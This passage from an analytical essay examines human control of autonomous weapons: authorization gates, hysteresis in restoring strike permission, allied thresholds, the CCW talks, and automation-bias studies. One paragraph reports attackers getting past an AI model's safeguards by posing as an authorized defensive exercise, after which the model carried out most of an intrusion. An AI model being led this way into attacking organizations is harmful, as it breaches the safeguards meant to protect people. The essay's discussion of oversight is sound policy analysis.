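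Any such threshold depends on people who understand the machine. *Fighting with Robots* (Bradley, 2025) begins with an "all-robot" Ukrainian ground and air attack on a Russian position in the Kharkiv region in December 2024. Bradley, an Army colonel, wants future leaders to learn programming languages such as Python and C++, build and repair robots, and understand networks and cybersecurity. The proposed officer training would include more robotics, coding and AI, with robotics competitions for practice in solving problems under stress. The article is about education and does not discuss who should authorize lethal force. But the two are connected, because an operator who knew that the Reaper would treat silence as permission could have refused first and thought about it afterwards. Coding lessons alone would not teach an operator how a particular weapon behaves.

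### Building permission into the machine

Burak Oktenli's 2026 articles propose ways to keep a weapon within the limits of its authority. In June he wrote for the Modern War Institute about an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He argues that the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure that judgment comes before the machine acts.

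Oktenli traces the gap to three features of fast machines. If a weapon acts by default and finishes before a person can review the action, it has in practice acted without authority. Steps that each look harmless can also add up to serious harm, which checking each step separately will miss. And an enemy may use deception to get past a system's safeguards. His example is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers got past a model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations.

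His remedy begins with a mechanism, separate from the AI, that permits or blocks its actions, preferably with a hardware component the AI can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the weapon would pause for a limited time and abort unless authorized. Its autonomy would depend on the stakes. It could reposition itself or collect more sensor data freely, but a strike that risked irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure, would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would see only four possible outcomes: the weapon acts, hands the decision to a person, holds or aborts.

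This would probably have saved the six people in Trabucco's scenario, since no approval came before the deadline. For the most dangerous strikes, it would also restore the positive action she considers self-defeating. Both authors care about decisions made in advance, but Oktenli uses the design stage to guarantee that an operator decides later, while Trabucco wants forms of control that don't depend on that later decision.

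The outside check must detect that houses are nearby, and if it relies on the same faulty map or camera as the weapon, it may approve the same mistake. Oktenli would have the system turn to a person when trust in its inputs drops, but that works only if something detects the problem. He also reports no trials, so it is unclear how many legitimate targets would escape during the pause. He answers the objection that such checks slow armies down by arguing that commanders won't confidently use a weapon whose actions they can't limit. This is plausible, though an army that is losing may use one anyway.

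Even a well-designed limit can fail when a weapon regains permission it has lost. Oktenli wrote about this problem in August, again for the Modern War Institute. A loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target, loses its radio link and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws some of its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission at once, an enemy who jams in short pulses can influence when the weapon is free to fire.

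Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. To regain permission, the weapon would need good evidence that persists, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. Engineers call this kind of delay hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping around 20. If smoke had hidden the Reaper's target for ten seconds and the camera had then got one clear view just before the deadline, that view would not have been enough under Oktenli's rule to restore permission to fire.

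Oktenli wants people to decide, before the weapon is used, what evidence each kind of action requires. They would also set separate conditions for losing and regaining permission to act. A permission would lapse if the evidence behind it changed, for example because the weapon had picked up a different target track. Testers would try to trick the weapon into regaining permission too early. The Pentagon's newer test procedures already call for electronic attack and degraded conditions, but Oktenli says they do not yet include changes in a weapon's permissions as a standard measurement. He sets no universal time for regaining permission, because a defensive system under mass attack can't wait as long as a munition near civilians can.

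An enemy who knew the rule could jam constantly to create an area safe from attack. Oktenli replies that a weapon without permission to attack could still navigate, track targets, relay data or return to a designated area, and that some targets might remain eligible if several onboard sensors agreed. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an enemy may not mind a drone that can watch but not shoot. The rule prevents some attacks in order to avoid firing on bad evidence, and how worthwhile that is depends on who is nearby.

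In November, Oktenli (2026) extended the question of authorization to the Army's connected software in *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* The article starts with a brigade staff and a supply route that may be impassable.

### Allies with different rules

Permission is harder to define when several countries share a system. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Defence Horizon Journal, 2026), Oktenli argues that NATO has learned to connect its members' machines without agreeing on when those machines may kill. One ally may require a person to authorize each engagement, another may let a weapon attack freely inside an approved area, and a third may treat the same action as routine self-defense. National policies do differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control,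 while American policy allows them under certain conditions.

Suppose one ally owned the Reaper, a second supplied the data on the vehicle, and a commander from a third had configured the network connecting them. Oktenli identifies all three as plausibly responsible for a strike, and no one has chosen among them in advance. The second ally might learn only afterwards that it had helped carry out an attack its own rules prohibited.

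He proposes that each country declare its threshold for lethal action in machine-readable form. A shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and record which one it used. Allies would rehearse their disagreements in exercises. Oktenli adds in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* that such work has strategic value, because an enemy can't easily divide allies whose machines operate under clear, compatible and reversible authority.

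A coalition already has a commander, who could settle such matters by choosing the rules before an attack. Oktenli argues that autonomous systems work too fast for the commander to make a deliberate decision during the attack, but his own proposal requires somebody to choose the rules beforehand.

The strictest-rule default would have stopped the Reaper if any participating ally required explicit approval. It would also give the most cautious country a veto over what the shared system may do, which might tempt the others to keep their best weapons off the network. "Most restrictive" has no obvious meaning when one country limits attacks by place and another by type of target. The system could apply both limits and allow only strikes that satisfy every ally, but it would allow fewer strikes as more countries joined.

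## Where the views part: law, supervision and machine judgment

### Does the law require human control?

Trabucco argues that a weapon needs no separate test of human control once it has passed legal review. Article 36, the provision the British group is named after, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. If lawyers find that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in any setting, existing law already forbids it. A separate test of human control would then either repeat the law or ban weapons that comply with it.

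No general rule in force requires a person to approve each attack. The protocol places its main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers both a commander who approves an area and a gunner who picks a target. But it also requires them to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. That is hard when nobody is watching, unless the weapon itself can detect the mistake.

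Legal review is also too narrow to support Trabucco's argument. Reviewers examine a weapon and its expected uses, usually before it enters service, so they can't know whether a strike on a particular street next year will kill too many civilians. An ordinary rifle passes legal review, but a soldier can still commit a war crime with it. Passing review shows that a weapon can be used lawfully, but whether an attack is lawful depends on how people later use the weapon. Trabucco's own stages of control cover some of those later decisions, but she doesn't want a separate legal standard for them.

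States that want a binding rule worry that without one, each government will decide for itself how much control is enough. Austria warned in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

### The talks in Geneva

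States have pursued the question mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an umbrella treaty with 128 members and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding.

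At the group's session of 2–6 March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to them, the United States repeatedly argues that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions; that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignore it; and that people remain accountable for a weapon throughout its life, whatever the machine does.

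The best American point is that no single threshold suits both a gun that shoots down drones and a munition that loiters over a city. This is a good reason to vary the requirement by weapon, but one of the formulas that other states supported, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", already allows that. The word "control" remains in dispute because it suggests that someone can still affect what a weapon does after launch. A commander can exercise judgment and care before launching a weapon and then have no power over it. The argument about enemies who ignore the rules is unconvincing because it would count against every law of war.

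The experts adopted their report on 4 September after a long last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), IANS's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. They removed requirements that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack and that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, along with a provision on ethics. Human Rights Watch said the final text had also lost references to design and development, and to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out how a system reached a decision and who is responsible.

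The report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, so the United States joined a consensus that included the word "control", which it had refused in March. Russia, too, told the preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it wanted each state to choose its form and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Hardly anyone in Geneva now defends weapons without human control in principle. The dispute is over who decides what human control involves and whether a state that falls short has broken a rule.

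The report's definition of the weapons is also less settled than a consensus suggests. In December 2025, the *Rolling Text* of the CCW GGE on LAWS covered a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. The final version adds the words "in a way that results in loss of life". Read literally, these words might exclude a drone that destroys only unoccupied equipment. The definition also covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can do the same task. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, points out that a sensor or a piece of analytical software might then count as part of an autonomous weapon and need legal review. Horowitz and Kahn, who don't regard software that recommends targets as a weapon, would presumably object.

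During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft report as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo years of progress. The draft became weaker, but in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) the group still called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. That was a sensible tactical choice, since negotiators could have restored the lost provisions, but it depended on negotiations starting.

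### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations before the meeting, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, about three-quarters of the treaty's membership if all of them belong to it. Under the consensus rule, a single opposing state could still block the instrument.

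Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, likewise reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States in his headline, but the specific objections he records from that night are Russian. His evidence against the Americans concerns the earlier weakening of the text.

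The verb may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted a treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's members agreed only on an "instrument" whose legal status they have yet to settle. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Either Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028 unless both change their positions.

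Løvold concludes that states should look for a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008 and got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and pressure other states, but it would not directly restrain the armies with some of the most advanced weapons.

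### Can a person supervise a fast machine?

A rule on human control achieves little if the person in control simply agrees with the machine. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students using it caught about 59 percent of such events, while students without an aid caught 97 percent. Both groups' instruments showed the same information, so the aid had made its users less attentive.

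For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system whose testing was described as either more or less thorough. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most.

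This is the best evidence for optimism about supervision, because it suggests that education can help. It also gives armies a reason for caution, since a short course might move a recruit from healthy suspicion to misplaced trust. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in an online exercise, not trained operators. Although the study shows how knowledge and trust vary together, it doesn't show that a particular training program would make soldiers better at catching a weapon's mistakes.

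*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a later experiment with less reassuring results. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. They were then briefly shown a series of images of enemies and civilians, and had to classify one of the images from memory and decide whether to launch a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their choice. Although its advice was random, most participants reversed their decision when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

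The experimenters made the images hard to remember, and it is reasonable to listen to a second opinion when unsure. Participants also had not used the robot long enough to learn that its advice was worthless, a chance soldiers would have with a familiar system. Still, an operator looking at a blurred figure on a screen faces much the same uncertainty, and the experiment suggests that confident advice from a machine can worsen the decisions of people whose own judgment is fairly good.

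Reports from Gaza suggest that human approval may become a formality when the volume of targets is high. Mako and Al-Thani cite accounts in which Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each person recommended by Lavender, an AI-based targeting system with a reported error rate of 10 percent. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If the accounts are right, the reviews would still have satisfied a rule that merely required a person to approve each target, because Lavender recommended targets and was not an autonomous weapon.

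According to IANS, the *Washington Post* reported that the American military also used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person working without a break would have had about 86 seconds to review each target, while a staff of 50 could have spent more than an hour on each. The number of reviewers, which a commander can set before the fighting starts, therefore matters as much as the speed of the software.

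### The five-second rule

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a minimum decision window of five seconds. This is more practical than words such as "meaningful" or "appropriate" because an engineer can build it into a weapon and a tester can time it. It would also rule out a design that gives the operator half a second to object and then records silence as consent.

Five seconds is nevertheless very short for a decision to kill someone. The operator in Trabucco's imagined Reaper strike had fifteen seconds, and the reviewers in Gaza reportedly took about twenty. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. All these cases would meet a five-second minimum, and so would an operator who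 approved 720 strikes an hour.

For some defensive weapons, however, five seconds is too long. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers 1.5 kilometers in that time, roughly the effective range of a ship's Phalanx gun. If the gun had to wait for an operator after the missile came within range, it might never fire. Any general rule would need an exception for such weapons, and the Pentagon's directive already treats many of them separately.

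The proposal works better as a minimum requirement than as evidence of control. It protects civilians only if the weapon does not fire when the time runs out and the operator has enough information to use the time well. Testers could measure control more directly by planting false targets among real ones and counting how many the operators reject. If trained crews approve most of the false targets when given five seconds, they need more time, better displays or fewer targets. This test would also make the American standard of "appropriate" judgment somewhat more specific without imposing one threshold on every weapon.

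### Is the gap in machine judgment permanent?

If people supervise machines badly, one answer is to build machines that need less supervision. Ramos thinks this won't work in close combat because no amount of data will let a computer judge what a person intends. Those who disagree can point to how quickly AI has improved at tasks that once seemed to require human judgment. The main question is whether today's mistakes come from a lasting limit or from software that engineers can still improve.

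Engineers can plausibly keep improving how well software recognizes a rifle or a uniform. Intent is harder to recognize, since an image of a man at a window may not show what he means to do. A soldier can learn more by shouting a warning, waiting, moving to a better position or asking a neighbor. Engineers might give a machine some of these options, and if Arkin is right, it could often wait longer than the soldier. Ramos has good grounds for distrusting autonomous weapons in a crowded street now, but he hasn't shown that nobody will ever build better ones.

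There is little evidence from combat. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that armies have not yet used them widely. If software chose the soldiers who died in the ten-drone attack near Bakhmut, it could find and kill people in at least one battle. The deaths don't show that it could tell soldiers from civilians. Showing that would require evidence that the drones identified civilians, wounded men or friendly troops nearby and did not attack them.

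A strike that kills civilians is just as hard to interpret without a record of how it happened. In July 2026, a strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three people. Their deaths are evidence against machine judgment only if software selected the target. A person might have chosen it deliberately or by mistake, or jamming might have pushed a correctly aimed drone off course. Only the weapon's data and the orders given to its crew could show which of these happened. Traceability, which was dropped from the experts' report in September, would have helped investigators find out.
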